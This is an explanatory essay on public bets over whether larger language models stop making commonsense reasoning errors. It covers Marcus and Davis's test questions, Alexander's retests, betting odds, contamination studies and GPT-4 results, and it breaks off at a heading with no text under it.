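# Bets on whether larger language models will stop making reasoning errors

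## What is in dispute, and how does a bet test it?

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They write fluently, but they have made bad mistakes on questions that a child could think through. Since 2020, critics have published collections of these mistakes as evidence that the approach lacks something. Others have replied that larger models will get the same questions right, and a few people have publicly offered bets on whether they will.

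Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist who doubts that language models can become reliable reasoners just by getting larger. Ernest Davis, who wrote a book on representing commonsense knowledge in computers, devises many of the test questions with him. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, Marcus and Davis (2020) argued that OpenAI's newest model had no idea what it was talking about. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, is more optimistic about larger models, though less than his opponents sometimes suppose. He and Marcus traded essays and offers of bets in 2022.

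The dispute is about reasoning failures, meaning wrong answers to questions that a person could answer by thinking through a simple situation, such as where an object is or how many there are. In January 2020, for instance, Marcus gave OpenAI's GPT-2 a sentence about putting two trophies on a table and then adding another, and left the model to fill in the total. GPT-2 continued with "five trophies", as Alexander recounts in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*.

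### Prediction, scaling and the scaling hypothesis

A language model takes a passage of text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Software uses those probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the passage and runs the model again, repeating these steps to produce whole paragraphs. During training, an algorithm runs the model over an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside the network) to give more probability to the token that comes next in the text. Nobody programs in a rule about trophies, so if the model gets them right, it is because doing so helped with prediction.

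Scaling means making a language model larger and training it on more data with more computation, without changing its basic design. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. Marcus, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, describes it as "pretty much just GPT-2 but bigger". Before the 2020s, most AI researchers were looking for new architectures instead, according to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025).

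The essayist who writes as Gwern made the fullest early case for larger models in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). Gwern follows a model through training and considers what it must learn at each stage to keep lowering its prediction error, measured in bits per character. Random guessing gives an error of 8 bits. Matching the frequencies of letters and spaces lowers it to about 5, and learning to spell lowers it to 3 or 4. Once the model has learned which words go together, the error drops below 3, and at around 2 bits the sentences begin to make sense.

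After that the gains become tiny. Always matching "she" to a character named Janelle, instead of guessing the pronoun, improves a model's predictions by less than 0.02 bits per character. Remembering ten sentences later that a character has died improves them by less than 0.0001 bits. Yet people doing the same task reach about 0.7 bits per character, and Gwern argues that the remaining gap consists of details like who is alive, whether ice cream in a freezer melts, and what the guests at a dinner are scheming, so a model that closed the gap would have to get those right.

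The critics' case rests on doubts that Gwern also had about this argument, which he concedes resembles a magic trick. Closing the gap might take more text than exists. A model might go on absorbing surface facts forever, or abstraction might require a different architecture. The tiny numbers explain why the last improvements would require reasoning, but they also mean that training rewards reasoning very faintly, so a model could improve for a long time without getting much better at reasoning.

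GPT-3 persuaded Gwern that the doubts were mostly wrong. The evidence was a set of scaling laws, statistical relationships between a model's prediction error and the parameters, data and computation that went into it. For computation, Gwern used this one:

$$L = 2.57 \times C^{-0.048}$$

Here *L* is the error per token and *C* is the computation used in training, measured in petaflop/s-days (one is a day's work for a machine doing 10¹⁵ operations a second). GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which gives an error of about 1.73. A thousand times as much computation would give about 1.24. Every tenfold increase in computation therefore cuts the error by roughly 10%, and in 2020 the curve showed no sign of flattening.

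The formula doesn't predict which questions a model with an error of 1.24 would answer correctly. Gwern raised that question in the essay, answered "I don't know", and added that nobody else seemed to know either. People need bets because no equation predicts what a model will achieve from the computation used.

Gwern distinguishes two versions of the hypothesis. In the weak version, which he attributes to the laboratory DeepMind, researchers must still invent the right algorithms piece by piece and can then enlarge each piece. In the strong version, a simple design that scales well is enough, and more sophisticated behaviour emerges as the model grows. The public disputes concern the strong version, and "the scaling hypothesis" without a qualifier means the claim that scaling alone will keep producing new abilities, including reliable reasoning.

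### Four claims in one argument

"Larger models will stop making these mistakes" can mean at least four things.

1. A particular failure will go away. Some later model will say that there are three trophies.
2. Failures of that kind will become rare, including on questions that nobody has asked before.
3. Scaling alone will bring this about, with no new kind of mechanism.
4. The model that no longer fails will understand what it is talking about.

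People often switch between these claims, sometimes within a paragraph. Alexander's *My Bet* mostly defends the claim that particular failures go away. Marcus publishes a list of questions that a model gets wrong, and a year or two later a bigger model gets most of them right. Alexander says this does not refute Marcus about intelligence. He gives the example of ELIZA, an early chatbot that would greet you afresh if you typed "Hello" an hour into a conversation. A programmer could fix that without making ELIZA anything like a mind.

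In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, a reply to Alexander, Marcus accepts that the probability of a correct answer on any given example went up between GPT-2 and GPT-3. He denies that the newer systems have "cognitive models of the world", and he says that what matters is whether the same general kinds of error recur, even if the systems now handle the specific prompts that he and Davis typed in.

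If a newer model completes the trophy sentence with "three", it has got that sentence right, but this is little evidence of how often it fails on counting questions in general. A model that is right 60% of the time will quite often be right on any single question. The answer may be even weaker evidence if the developers trained on Marcus's published examples. Marcus raises this possibility, and outsiders cannot check it while companies keep their training data secret. To show that failures have become rare, someone has to write many new questions and count how many the model gets wrong.

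Correct answers can't show that scaling alone produced them unless you also know how the developers built the system. Marcus says he would count it as a real change of approach if the language model became one component of a larger design with, for example, a memory in which the system writes and reads symbolic propositions. He has long argued for such neurosymbolic systems, which join a neural network to explicit symbols and rules. The meaning of "scaling" has also changed. By December 2024, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, was arguing in a passage reposted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2024) that scaling now had to include the computation spent on a model after its training. People who bet on "scaling" in 2020 and in 2025 may therefore have bet on different things.

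Understanding is the hardest of the four to test. The objection, as Alexander understands it in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, is that a model could answer every reasoning question and still be doing something like consulting a giant lookup table. He replies that world-models come in degrees, in people too. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% against GPT-3's 63%, and asked whether the child had a world-model. One child is a small sample, but the question is fair, and it is a problem for anyone who treats a wrong answer as proof of no understanding at all.

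In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters and trained on more examples ...*, the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that human language is mainly for expressing and perceiving intentions, which GPT-3's makers did not design it to do. On that view, even a model that made no blunders could lack what people have. Neither Alexander nor Pinker would have to change his position if a model got the trophy count right. A bet can test whether a model understands only if both sides agree beforehand on a performance they will accept as a sign of understanding.

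Alexander gave one probability that a model would make few embarrassing errors and a different one that human-level AI would arrive without another paradigm shift.

### The parts of a bet

A usable bet has a claim, a date, stakes, resolution criteria (the written conditions that decide who has won) and a judge to apply them. Suppose that in 2021 Ann bets Ben that by the end of 2023 some publicly available language model will correctly answer at least 90 out of 100 new questions about counting household objects. Ann stakes $30 and Ben stakes $70. Carla, a teacher they both trust, will write the questions, ask the model each one once and mark the answers. A real bet would need more careful terms.

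The stakes carry information about belief. Write *S* for Ann's own stake, *W* for what she wins from Ben, and *p* for her chance of winning. She breaks even on average when

$$p \times W = (1 - p) \times S, \quad \text{so} \quad p = \frac{S}{S + W}$$

This *p* is the implied probability, which is the bettor's stake divided by the sum of both stakes. For Ann it is 30/(30 + 70), or 30%. For Ben, who wins if the models fall short, it is 70%. People often quote odds instead of stakes, and *Betting odds* (2015) gives the conversion. At odds of *x* to *y*, a winner gets the stake back plus *x*/*y* times the stake, so the implied probability is *y*/(*x* + *y*). Ann's odds are 7 to 3, which again gives 30%.

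The implied probability only sets a limit on what a bettor believes. If Ann cares only about the money, her accepting the bet shows that she puts her chances at 30% or higher, which could mean 35% or 99%. Say she thinks 50%, while Ben thinks the models have only a 10% chance of passing. Then each expects to gain $20 on average (for Ann, half of $70 minus half of $30; for Ben, nine tenths of $30 minus one tenth of $70). An onlooker learns only that their estimates lie on opposite sides of 30%.

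A forecaster who has published odds can make a bet more informative by offering to take either side at those odds. Someone who will take only one side probably believes the odds are different. A newspaper's public editor objected when the election forecaster Nate Silver offered a bet. The economist Alex Tabarrok replied in Marginal Revolution's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012) that Silver should be willing to take either side at the odds his model implied, which were then between 3 and 4 to 1 on Barack Obama. A coin toss could decide which side Silver got.

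### Why people bet in public, and what a stake can hide

The best reason to bet is that both parties have to say what they mean when they write terms a judge could apply. In Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs* (2013), Tabarrok quotes the economist Adam Ozimek's complaint that much blog writing conveys an attitude to a position without making any particular criticism of it. Agreeing on resolvable terms forces a specific claim, even if the bet later falls through.

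People also bet to show that they mean what they say. Tabarrok argues that a bet costs a bluffer more than it costs an honest forecaster, so willingness to bet signals honest belief. Most of the objections are to this argument.

One of them is a matter of arithmetic. *Betting odds* gives an example in which the economist Brad DeLong offered the economics blogger Noah Smith 50-to-1 odds against inflation going above 5%. Smith then offered someone else 25-to-1 odds against the same outcome. If the small stake in each bet was α, Smith would have collected 50α and paid out 25α if inflation had gone above 5%. If it stayed below, he lost α on one bet and won α on the other, so he could not lose overall, whatever he thought about inflation. Tabarrok grants the example but thinks it unusual, since most personal bets have no matching bet. That seems right for bets on language models, at least where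 the two people involved set their own unusual terms.

Tyler Cowen, who writes Marginal Revolution with Tabarrok, objects on psychological grounds. He thinks the main reward of small personal bets is pride, and compares them to loyalty to a sports team. In Bet On It's *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation*, the economist Bryan Caplan, who disagrees with Cowen, quotes a slogan for this view, that portfolios reveal beliefs while bets reveal "personality traits and public posturing". The same stake can also be painful for one person and trivial for another. Robin Hanson, an economist who favours betting, lists among the reasons for people's distaste, in Overcoming Bias' *Why Do Bets Look Bad?*, that bets seem to favour whoever has more to wager. A large stake from a rich person with an audience may show little more than wealth or a desire for attention.

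Refusing a bet is even weaker evidence. Cowen worried in Marginal Revolution's *Must you bet your views?* (2009) that a duty to bet would become a tax on ideas, since a writer with opinions on hundreds of topics might face hundreds of challengers. The economist Scott Sumner, writing on Econlib in 2024, says he stays out because small sums don't matter to him at his age, collecting them is a nuisance, and he can't be sure that a stranger will pay. Doubt about payment raises the probability of winning that a bettor needs to break even. If Ann thinks there is only an even chance that Ben will hand over his $70, winning is worth $35 to her on average, and her break-even probability rises from 30% to 30/(30 + 35), or about 46%. She could sincerely believe that the models have a 40% chance and still be right to decline.

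A contributor to *Should you announce your bets publicly?* points out that a dollar is worth less in a future where AI has made everybody much richer. Someone who puts the chance of such growth at 50% might therefore accept odds of 1 to 4 on its not happening, as a kind of insurance, even though those odds imply an 80% belief that it won't happen. The more transformative the event, the less you can infer from the stakes about what the bettor expects.

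The remaining reason to bet is to leave a record. Hanson (1990), in *Could Gambling Save Science*, proposed that scientists formally stake their reputations on disputed claims, because academic institutions tend to reward being popular over being right. Caplan concedes in Bet On It's *What a Bet Shows* that a single bet is usually only marginal evidence, and relies instead on his long-run record, which was then 14 wins in 14 bets. If every bet had been even-chance, he would have had about a 1 in 16,000 chance of winning them all by luck. But not all of them were. Sumner, who admires the record, looked through the list and found that many of the bets were lopsided, against people who had taken foolish positions. A long winning streak therefore reflects skill in choosing opponents as well as good judgement about the world.

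## What does it show when a newer model passes a question an older one failed?

In June 2022, Alexander retested two lists of questions that Marcus had used against GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the scores looked like good support for scaling. Marcus and Davis reran a much longer list the same month and found hardly any change. Much of the difference between these results comes from how each side chose its questions and ran the models.

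### The questions from 2020

In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (The Gradient, January 2020), Marcus gave GPT-2 the beginnings of passages to continue. GPT-2 correctly named Greek as the language of a speaker who had grown up in Athens, and it was also right about Rome, Rio de Janeiro and Shanghai. It did worse with less famous places, naming Creole for a speaker from Mykonos and English for one from Hamburg. For a passage about putting one cookie on each of four plates, GPT-2 gave the total as "24, 5 as a topping and 2 as the filling".

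GPT-2's answers also varied a lot from one trial to the next. Three runs of the same passage about a man from Delphi had him speaking Greek, Latin and Coptic Arabic. The variation comes from how the software picks tokens, which involves an amount of chance set by a parameter called temperature. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, and at higher temperatures it sometimes takes a less probable one. The same model can therefore pass a question on one attempt and fail it on the next.

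In August 2020, Marcus and Davis published six GPT-3 failures. In one, a thirsty narrator with a bad cold stirs a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued with "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3's solution was to cut the door in half with a table saw and remove the top half. In a third, a lawyer's suit trousers are stained but his bathing suit is clean, and in GPT-3's continuation he wears the bathing suit to court, where a bailiff escorts him in.

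The six came from 157 tests that Marcus and Davis (2020) published in full in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, and they call these totals "essentially meaningless". They had first tried their prompts on AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped every prompt the game answered sensibly. They kept no record of how many they dropped, so nobody can work out from the list how often GPT-3 failed on ordinary questions.

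They also ran most prompts twice, at temperatures 0 and 0.7. For two of the six published failures, the model answered correctly at the other setting. On one prompt, it proposed sawing a door in half in one run and taking the table apart in the other.

### The retest and the longer rerun

Alexander gave a more advanced version of GPT-3 the old prompts, word for word. By his count in Astral Codex Ten, it passed between five and seven of the nine questions that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly you grade the answers. Its answers now included three trophies, four cookies, and Greek as the language of the speaker from Mykonos.

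He gave the newer version 4.5 points on the six questions that the original GPT-3 had failed. It got half a point on the lawyer question because its continuation included an acknowledgment that a bathing suit is not normal court attire, but also an excuse for wearing one. It clearly failed on a story in which Penny tells Janet not to buy Jack a top because he already has one. In the model's continuation, Penny adds, "He will like a bottom."

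Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, responded by rerunning the 2020 list, which had 80 prompts after they removed repeats. They found fewer bizarre answers, but the success rate had risen only from 45% to 50%. On Alexander's six questions, they counted three right answers, one flawed and two wrong. Some of the gap between their score and his is due to chance, since the model's answers varied between runs. In his run of the cranberry story, the narrator takes a cautious sip, which he marked as correct, while in theirs the model predicted that the drink would not taste great, which they marked as flawed.

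Davis's main objection, which Marcus quotes, is that Alexander only tested examples that the old version got wrong, "so he couldn't detect backsliding." The result on a question that the old model failed can only stay the same or improve. To find out whether the new model is better overall, a tester also has to repeat the questions that the old one passed. In an example from Davis and Marcus, six frogs are on a log, two leave and three join. GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022. Davis and Marcus accept that new models tend to improve on average on whatever their makers measure, but nobody makes sure that a new model still passes everything the old one passed.

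The objection is correct, but the frog prompt is a poor example of it. Marcus and Davis ran that prompt only at temperature 0 in 2020, and the 2022 rerun used only 0.7. Their overall comparison has the same problem. The 2020 list labels every test with its temperature, and counting the tests at each temperature separately gives a different result.

| Run | Successes | Flawed | Failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
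| 2020, temperature 0 | 48 of 82 (59%) | 5 | 29 |
| 2020, temperature 0.7 | 23 of 75 (31%) | 11 | 41 |
| 2022, temperature 0.7 | 40 of 80 (50%) | 8 | 32 |

At similar settings, the success rate rose from 31% to 50%, much more than the five-point rise that Davis and Marcus report. The comparison is still rough, because the 2020 runs at 0.7 used two additional sampling options and the 2020 list contains near-duplicates.

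The newer version also did worse on some questions. In one story a traveller is walking north to a bridge, and a hotel keeper has warned that anyone who reaches a large Masonic lodge has gone too far. The traveller looks up and sees the lodge. In 2020 GPT-3 continued the story correctly at both settings, and Marcus and Davis counted one of these continuations among its more impressive successes. The 2022 version recommended continuing north.

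### How much improvement luck can produce

Retesting only failures has a second problem, which would exist even if no model ever got worse. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of passing each of 100 questions. It will fail about 40 of them. Give the same model a second try at those 40 and it will pass about 24, without having improved at all. In general, if there are *N* questions and the chance of passing each is *p*, the expected number of these spurious improvements is

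$$N \times (1 - p) \times p$$

Someone who looked only at the 40 failures would conclude that the model had fixed more than half of its mistakes. But repeating the other 60 questions would produce about 24 new failures (60 × 0.4), and the total score would still be about 60.

The calculation assumes that every question is equally uncertain. If a model's result on each question never changes, asking it the failed questions again produces no passes. Real models fall between these two cases, so you need to know how the old model does on a second attempt at the questions it failed.

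GPT-3 failed six questions, but Marcus and Davis had also run five of them at the other setting, and it passed two. If we take that as a rough 40% chance of passing each question on a second attempt, we would expect the old model to pass two or three of the six on a repeat, and at least four about 18% of the time. Alexander's count of 4.5 passes for the newer model is better than that, but not by enough to prove much, and the three passes that Davis and Marcus counted could easily be luck.

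The improvement over GPT-2 is harder to attribute to chance. Marcus reports that GPT-2 scored about 20.6% on his pilot benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule). If it had a 20.6% chance of passing each of Alexander's nine questions, it would pass five or more only about 2% of the time. The 2% figure is approximate because the benchmark contained different questions, but it is consistent with Marcus's concession that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 on any given example.

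Critics' lists have the opposite bias, since a person who asks many questions and publishes the failures makes any imperfect model look worse than it is. Davis and Marcus are unusually open about this. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, Davis (2022) calls the results "somewhat cherry-picked for failure" and says he left out about ten runs of one story that GPT-3 had got right.

### Were the answers wrong?

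Several of the prompts look more like the openings of stories than questions, and it isn't obvious what the right continuation is. In one 2020 test, a diner has no spoon and tries to drink soup with his eyeglasses. GPT-3 had him ask a neighbour to share a spoon. Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure because nobody in a restaurant does that, but it is hard to say what a sensible ending would be.

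Alexander makes this argument about a prompt on which language someone who grew up in Trenton, New Jersey, speaks fluently. GPT-2 and the newer GPT-3 both answered "Spanish", but Marcus wanted "English". Alexander points out that Americans rarely tell each other they are fluent in English, so a speaker who mentions fluency probably means another language. When he rewrote the prompt to ask about the first language of someone from Trenton, the model answered "English".

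He did the same with a prompt about keys left in a pub. The original wording ends with "My keys are now", and the model's completion put them in the speaker's purse. Given a plainer version about keys on a table in a bar, the model answered that they would be gone by morning. When he asked directly where the keys were, it answered that they were on the table in the bar.

Marcus and Davis anticipated this defence in 2020. They got GPT-3 to pass the cranberry question by rewording it as a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures, but they objected that you cannot know in advance which wording will work. Trying more wordings also raises the chance of a pass, because each one is another attempt. A model with a 40% chance of passing on each wording will pass on at least one of three about 78% of the time.

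A fairer method is to fix one wording in advance and use it for every question. The LessWrong post *is gpt 3 capable of reasoning* comes close to this. It sets up a conversation with the physicist Stephen Hawking, described as a very smart man who answers clearly and correctly, and puts Marcus's GPT-2 questions to him directly. GPT-3, writing Hawking's lines, handled all of them well. If GPT-3 could answer these questions in one format and not in another, some of the original failures happened because the model did not recognise that it was being tested.

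People don't always give the expected answer either. Surge AI, a company that recruits people to evaluate language models, gave five of Marcus's prompts to its own workers for *humans vs gary marcus*. Of 15 people who finished the lawyer's story, seven chose some pair of trousers, six chose the bathing suit and two avoided the issue. Two thirds of the answers to the language prompts named the obvious language, but one answer to the Mykonos prompt was Dothraki, a fictional language from *Game of Thrones*. Half of the answers about the keys put them somewhere other than the pub. The samples are tiny. Surge AI says it asked 15 people per prompt, but it prints only five answers for each language prompt and ten for the keys.

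Whoever wrote "Dothraki" presumably knows what people speak on a Greek island, so the prompt is a poor test of that knowledge in people, and probably in models too. But Surge AI is too generous when it declares GPT-3 the winner on the bathing suit prompt. Several of the workers who chose the bathing suit were plainly joking about the consequences, while in GPT-3's 2020 version the bailiff lets the lawyer in and nothing suggests that anything is odd.

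Alexander also compared GPT-3 with the five-year-old, who scored 73% to GPT-3's 63%. The two lists have fifteen questions in total, so those scores correspond to 11 and 9.5 points. Luck could easily produce a gap of a question and a half.

### GPT-4 and remembered answers

In 2023 a reader of Alexander's post put all fifteen questions to GPT-4, OpenAI's next large model, which answered them all correctly. A model with a 63% chance on each question would get all fifteen right about once in a thousand attempts, so luck is a very unlikely explanation. The reader had first told GPT-4 to complete the prompts briefly, which may have helped it treat them as questions, but the particular failures on those two lists had gone away, as Alexander predicted.

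By then the questions had been on the web for up to three years, which strengthens Marcus's suspicion of contamination (the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data). Alexander had checked for this in 2022 by trying a similar new question alongside each old one, and he concluded that OpenAI had not patched Marcus's examples by hand. The check was sensible, but his post doesn't print most of the new questions, so readers can't judge how different they were. Someone also tried reworded versions on GPT-4 and found that it did just as well, but they tried only a couple.

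Reading the old articles could help a model, because Marcus and Davis printed right answers as well as wrong ones. They recommended tipping the dining table on its side or taking off its legs, and in their comment on Jack's top they gave the ending they had in mind. Alexander's post then added a set of improved answers with ticks beside them.

None of this makes it likely that GPT-4 passed only because it had memorised the answers. But the bet Marcus offered in return in 2022 was that he and Davis could still find failures in GPT-4 with new questions.

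### Changing the questions

More recent researchers test for contamination by altering a well-known question so that the original answer is wrong. A model that works the problem out should still answer correctly, while one that relies on memory will tend to give the old answer.

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) tests models on 97 logic puzzles that are common on the internet, and on a rewritten version of each that looks similar but is trivially easy. For example, an easy version of the puzzle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river might give the farmer a boat large enough for all of them. Every model did much better on the originals, scoring between 64% and 94%, although anyone who reasons about the puzzles should find the rewritten versions easier. Some of the wrong solutions to the easy versions reproduced the original puzzle's solution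 almost exactly.

A failure on an easy version could still mean that the model can't do the reasoning, so the researchers added a third version of each puzzle, with the same logic and answer as the easy one but a new setting and wording. If a model fails the easy version, which resembles the famous puzzle, but passes the third, it can do the reasoning, and the familiar text causes its mistake.

For *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) made 149 altered versions of 25 famous puzzles, keeping the reasoning structure but changing the details and solutions. The eleven models they tested were nearly perfect on the originals but did significantly worse than people on the altered versions. Here too, models confidently repeated old solutions that no longer fitted.

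*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine models on real riddles and on questions that look like riddles but contain no trick. The models averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the imitations. In about half of the imitation trials, they looked for an inventive answer when the question needed only a literal one. The paper also tested memory directly, by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle and letting it write the rest. Some models reproduced as many as 43% of the riddles almost word for word, and the models that remembered more also scored higher on the real riddles (a rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 would mean identical orderings). A high score on well-known riddles therefore partly measures memory.

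Accuracy varied widely between models, though, from 58.5% over all the questions for DeepSeek V3.1 to 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If real and imitation riddles counted equally, as the averages suggest, Gemini 3.1 Pro must have got at least 82% of the imitations right to reach 91%, even with a perfect score on the real riddles. So the best model in the study mostly avoided the trap, and laboratories have released newer models since.

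Recent models still fail some altered questions when the material is harder. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) takes 53 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, in which contestants infer the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few translated examples, and changes the examples, in some versions by random deletion. Three frontier models gave some answers that contradicted the altered text, so they can't have derived those answers from it. They may have remembered the published solutions or fallen back on patterns from widely used languages, and the study does not separate these explanations. It also leaves out the modes in which models reason at length before answering, which are the most likely to do better.

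A low score on altered questions is good evidence that a model relies on memory when a text looks familiar, but it doesn't reliably show how often the model fails on ordinary new questions, because the researchers designed the altered ones to mislead. Some of the errors may also resemble the Trenton answer. If a famous puzzle is missing one detail, a model might reasonably treat the omission as a copying mistake and answer the original puzzle. Researchers could easily check this by stating in the prompt that the wording is deliberate. Other researchers avoid famous texts by making a puzzle longer until models fail. To estimate an ordinary failure rate, researchers should write new questions without first trying them on a model, keep every question, and ask each one several times.

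## What did Marcus and Alexander offer to bet in 2022?

In June 2022, Marcus replied to Alexander's essay in Astral Codex Ten the day after it came out and offered him a bet. Alexander turned it down and published five predictions with probabilities, two of which Marcus accepted. The exchange lasted about a week and left a useful record of what each man believed, but it probably didn't produce a bet that anyone could collect on.

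### The offer on GPT-4

Marcus offered to bet that if OpenAI gave him and Davis unrestricted access to GPT-4 when it came out, they would find "lots of examples of failures" in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. He assumed that GPT-4 would have basically the same architecture as GPT-3 but more training data. The other terms were "to be negotiated".

He asked for unrestricted access because of what had happened with GPT-3. In 2020 Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, promised to invite the two critics to try the model, but the invitation never came. They had a stranger from Twitter with a GPT-3 account run their tests, and didn't feel they could ask for many.

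Alexander declined because he also expected them to find many problems. In his next post, Marcus called his own offer a "sucker bet" and said Alexander had been wise to refuse.

The trouble is that "they will find lots of failures" follows from both men's views. A bet can only tell two views apart if they give different probabilities to the result. Suppose Marcus thought he had a 99% chance of winning and Alexander thought Marcus had a 97% chance (both numbers are invented). An onlooker who began with no preference between their views, and then saw Marcus win, should put the probability that Marcus's view is the right one at

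$$\frac{0.99}{0.99 + 0.97} \approx 50.5\%$$

An onlooker would therefore have learned almost nothing from a win for Marcus and much more from a loss, but both men thought a loss very unlikely. They would also have struggled to agree on stakes, since only odds implying a 97% to 99% chance of Marcus winning would have appealed to both.

Any imperfect model will fail some questions if you ask it enough of them. Two people might ask 200 in a day. A model that fails 40% of them would produce about 80 failures, one that fails 5% about 10, and one that fails 1% about 2. Dropping from 40% to 5% would be a large improvement, but ten failures would still be enough for a blog post.

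The offer would have stayed safe for years. *BrainBench* (2026) tests language models on common-sense questions in categories such as "red herring overload" and "naive physics error". On questions with an unstated physical constraint, the models averaged 40%, and the best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, got 73%. Someone with a free day could therefore still have found lots of failures nearly four years after Marcus made his offer. But on the naive physics questions GPT-4o scored 40% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93%. Marcus's terms would have paid him against either model, although one of them failed far more often than the other. (The category names suggest that many of these questions are traps, so the scores say little about ordinary ones.)

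### How the two could have repaired it

They could have bet on a failure rate, starting from the 40% of questions that GPT-3 failed when Davis and Marcus reran their old list that week. Davis could have agreed to write 100 new questions of the same kinds, without trying them on a model first, and to ask GPT-4 each one once. Alexander would win if GPT-4 failed 30 or fewer. If its true failure rate were still 40%, he would win by luck about 2% of the time. If the rate had dropped to 20%, he would lose by luck less than 1% of the time.

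It isn't clear that Marcus would have accepted. He had already conceded that GPT-4 might make "fewer absolute howlers per attempt" than GPT-3, but he still didn't expect it to have a genuine causal model of the world, which mattered most to him.

The parties could have set a human baseline by giving the same questions to people and requiring GPT-4 to do at least as well. That would have dealt with odd questions like the one about the lawyer's bathing suit, which people also answer oddly, but the parties would have had to agree on which people to test. Alexander pointed out that reasoning which seems trivial to educated adults isn't trivial to everybody. He quoted the Soviet psychologist Luria's interviews with Uzbek peasants. Luria told one man that all bears are white where there is always snow, and that there is always snow in Novaya Zemlya. Luria then asked what colour the bears there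 were, and the man replied that he had only seen black bears and did not talk about what he had not seen.

Marcus answered that a general AI should outperform people at things people are bad at. He said nobody could prove they had built one by showing that it makes arithmetic errors. He would presumably have wanted attentive adults as the baseline, while Alexander suggested a ten-year-old. Either baseline would work for a bet if they chose it beforehand.

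They could also have limited the search. Marcus put a limit on the time but none on the number of attempts. If he and Davis had counted every question and stopped at the tenth failure, the expected number of questions would have been

$$\frac{10}{f}$$

where *f* is the failure rate. That comes to 25 questions at a rate of 40%, 200 at 5% and 1,000 at 1%. The same day of poking at the model would then have produced an estimate of how hard it was to break. They would have needed a maximum prompt length too, because Marcus thought it might take three paragraphs to break GPT-4 where one had been enough for GPT-3. A count like this measures how well a model holds up against two experienced critics, who will go back to any weakness they find. Its failure rate on ordinary questions would be lower.

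### What Marcus and Davis found in GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and kept its architecture, size and training data secret. In *GPT-4’s successes, and GPT-4’s failures*, Marcus complained that this made it impossible to explain the model's successes or predict its failures. The secrecy would also have let whoever was losing the bet argue that it was off, because Marcus's offer assumed basically the same architecture as GPT-3 and no outsider could check whether GPT-4 had it.

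In that essay, Marcus judged GPT-4 to be better than its predecessors quantitatively but not qualitatively. Later that month he wrote in Communications of the ACM that its strengths and weaknesses were "qualitatively the same as before". He also reported a complaint from Davis that OpenAI had begun adding users' experiments to its training data, which would make it hard to test a model on anything new. Davis was more cautious by August, when he wrote in a comment on Aaronson's blog that OpenAI might be using conversations with users in some way, but that as far as he knew it hadn't said so explicitly.

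The most useful numbers come from tests that Davis and Scott Aaronson ran in the summer of 2023. Aaronson, a computer scientist best known for his work on quantum computing, was on leave at OpenAI and much more impressed by the models than Davis was. They wrote 105 original maths and science problems and gave them to GPT-4 with two plug-ins (add-on tools), one for using the calculation service Wolfram Alpha and one for writing and running programs. Aaronson reports in *Testing GPT-4 with math plugins* that GPT-4 did very well on several of his own questions, such as how long it would take to send a human genome over WiFi. It failed most of the laborious calculations that Davis preferred. The two testers got different impressions of the same model from their own questions, which is a good reason to specify in a bet who writes the questions.

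Of the 105 problems, 53 needed almost no calculation, and Davis thought a person who had the basic facts should be able to do them mentally. GPT-4 got 28 of these (53%) completely right with one plug-in and 31 (58%) with the other. The problems were true-or-false or multiple-choice, so guessing would have produced some of the correct answers.

One of GPT-4's failures resembles an earlier failure by GPT-3. The GPT-3 list included an astronaut in the Moon's Sea of Tranquility who looks towards the Earth during a solar eclipse, and in 2022 GPT-3 answered that she would see a black disk where the sun should be. In 2023 Davis asked what an astronaut in the same place would see during a solar eclipse when looking in the direction of the sun. The Moon is then between the Earth and the sun, so for someone on the side facing the Earth, the sun is beneath the ground. The right answer was the Moon's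 surface, lit by light from the Earth. GPT-4 chose "the sun" with both plug-ins.

Results like these make it very likely that Marcus would have won his bet. Other critics also found failures easily. *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (2023) goes through 21 problems and concludes that the model is "utterly incapable of reasoning", a much stronger claim than 21 problems can support. These failures don't count against Alexander, who had said he expected them.

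Nobody seems to have measured the more important change, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, on the common-sense questions. Davis's list of tests in *Reports on Informal Experiments* includes no rerun of them on GPT-4. The nearest thing is Davis (2024), *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*, which repeated the 105 science problems on o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to write out long intermediate work before it answers. It got 48 of the 53 low-calculation problems right, up from about 30 in the earlier test. Some of that gain could come from contamination, since Davis had put the problems online in 2023, but the gain is large.

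Davis and Marcus, in *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later*, then conceded that newer models no longer made GPT-3's specific mistakes, but listed new ones, including an answer that an astronaut on the far side of the Moon could see the Earth. "Any one example can be fixed," they wrote, "but examples keep rolling in". That is true, and would remain so for a long time even if failures became very rare.

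### Alexander's five statements

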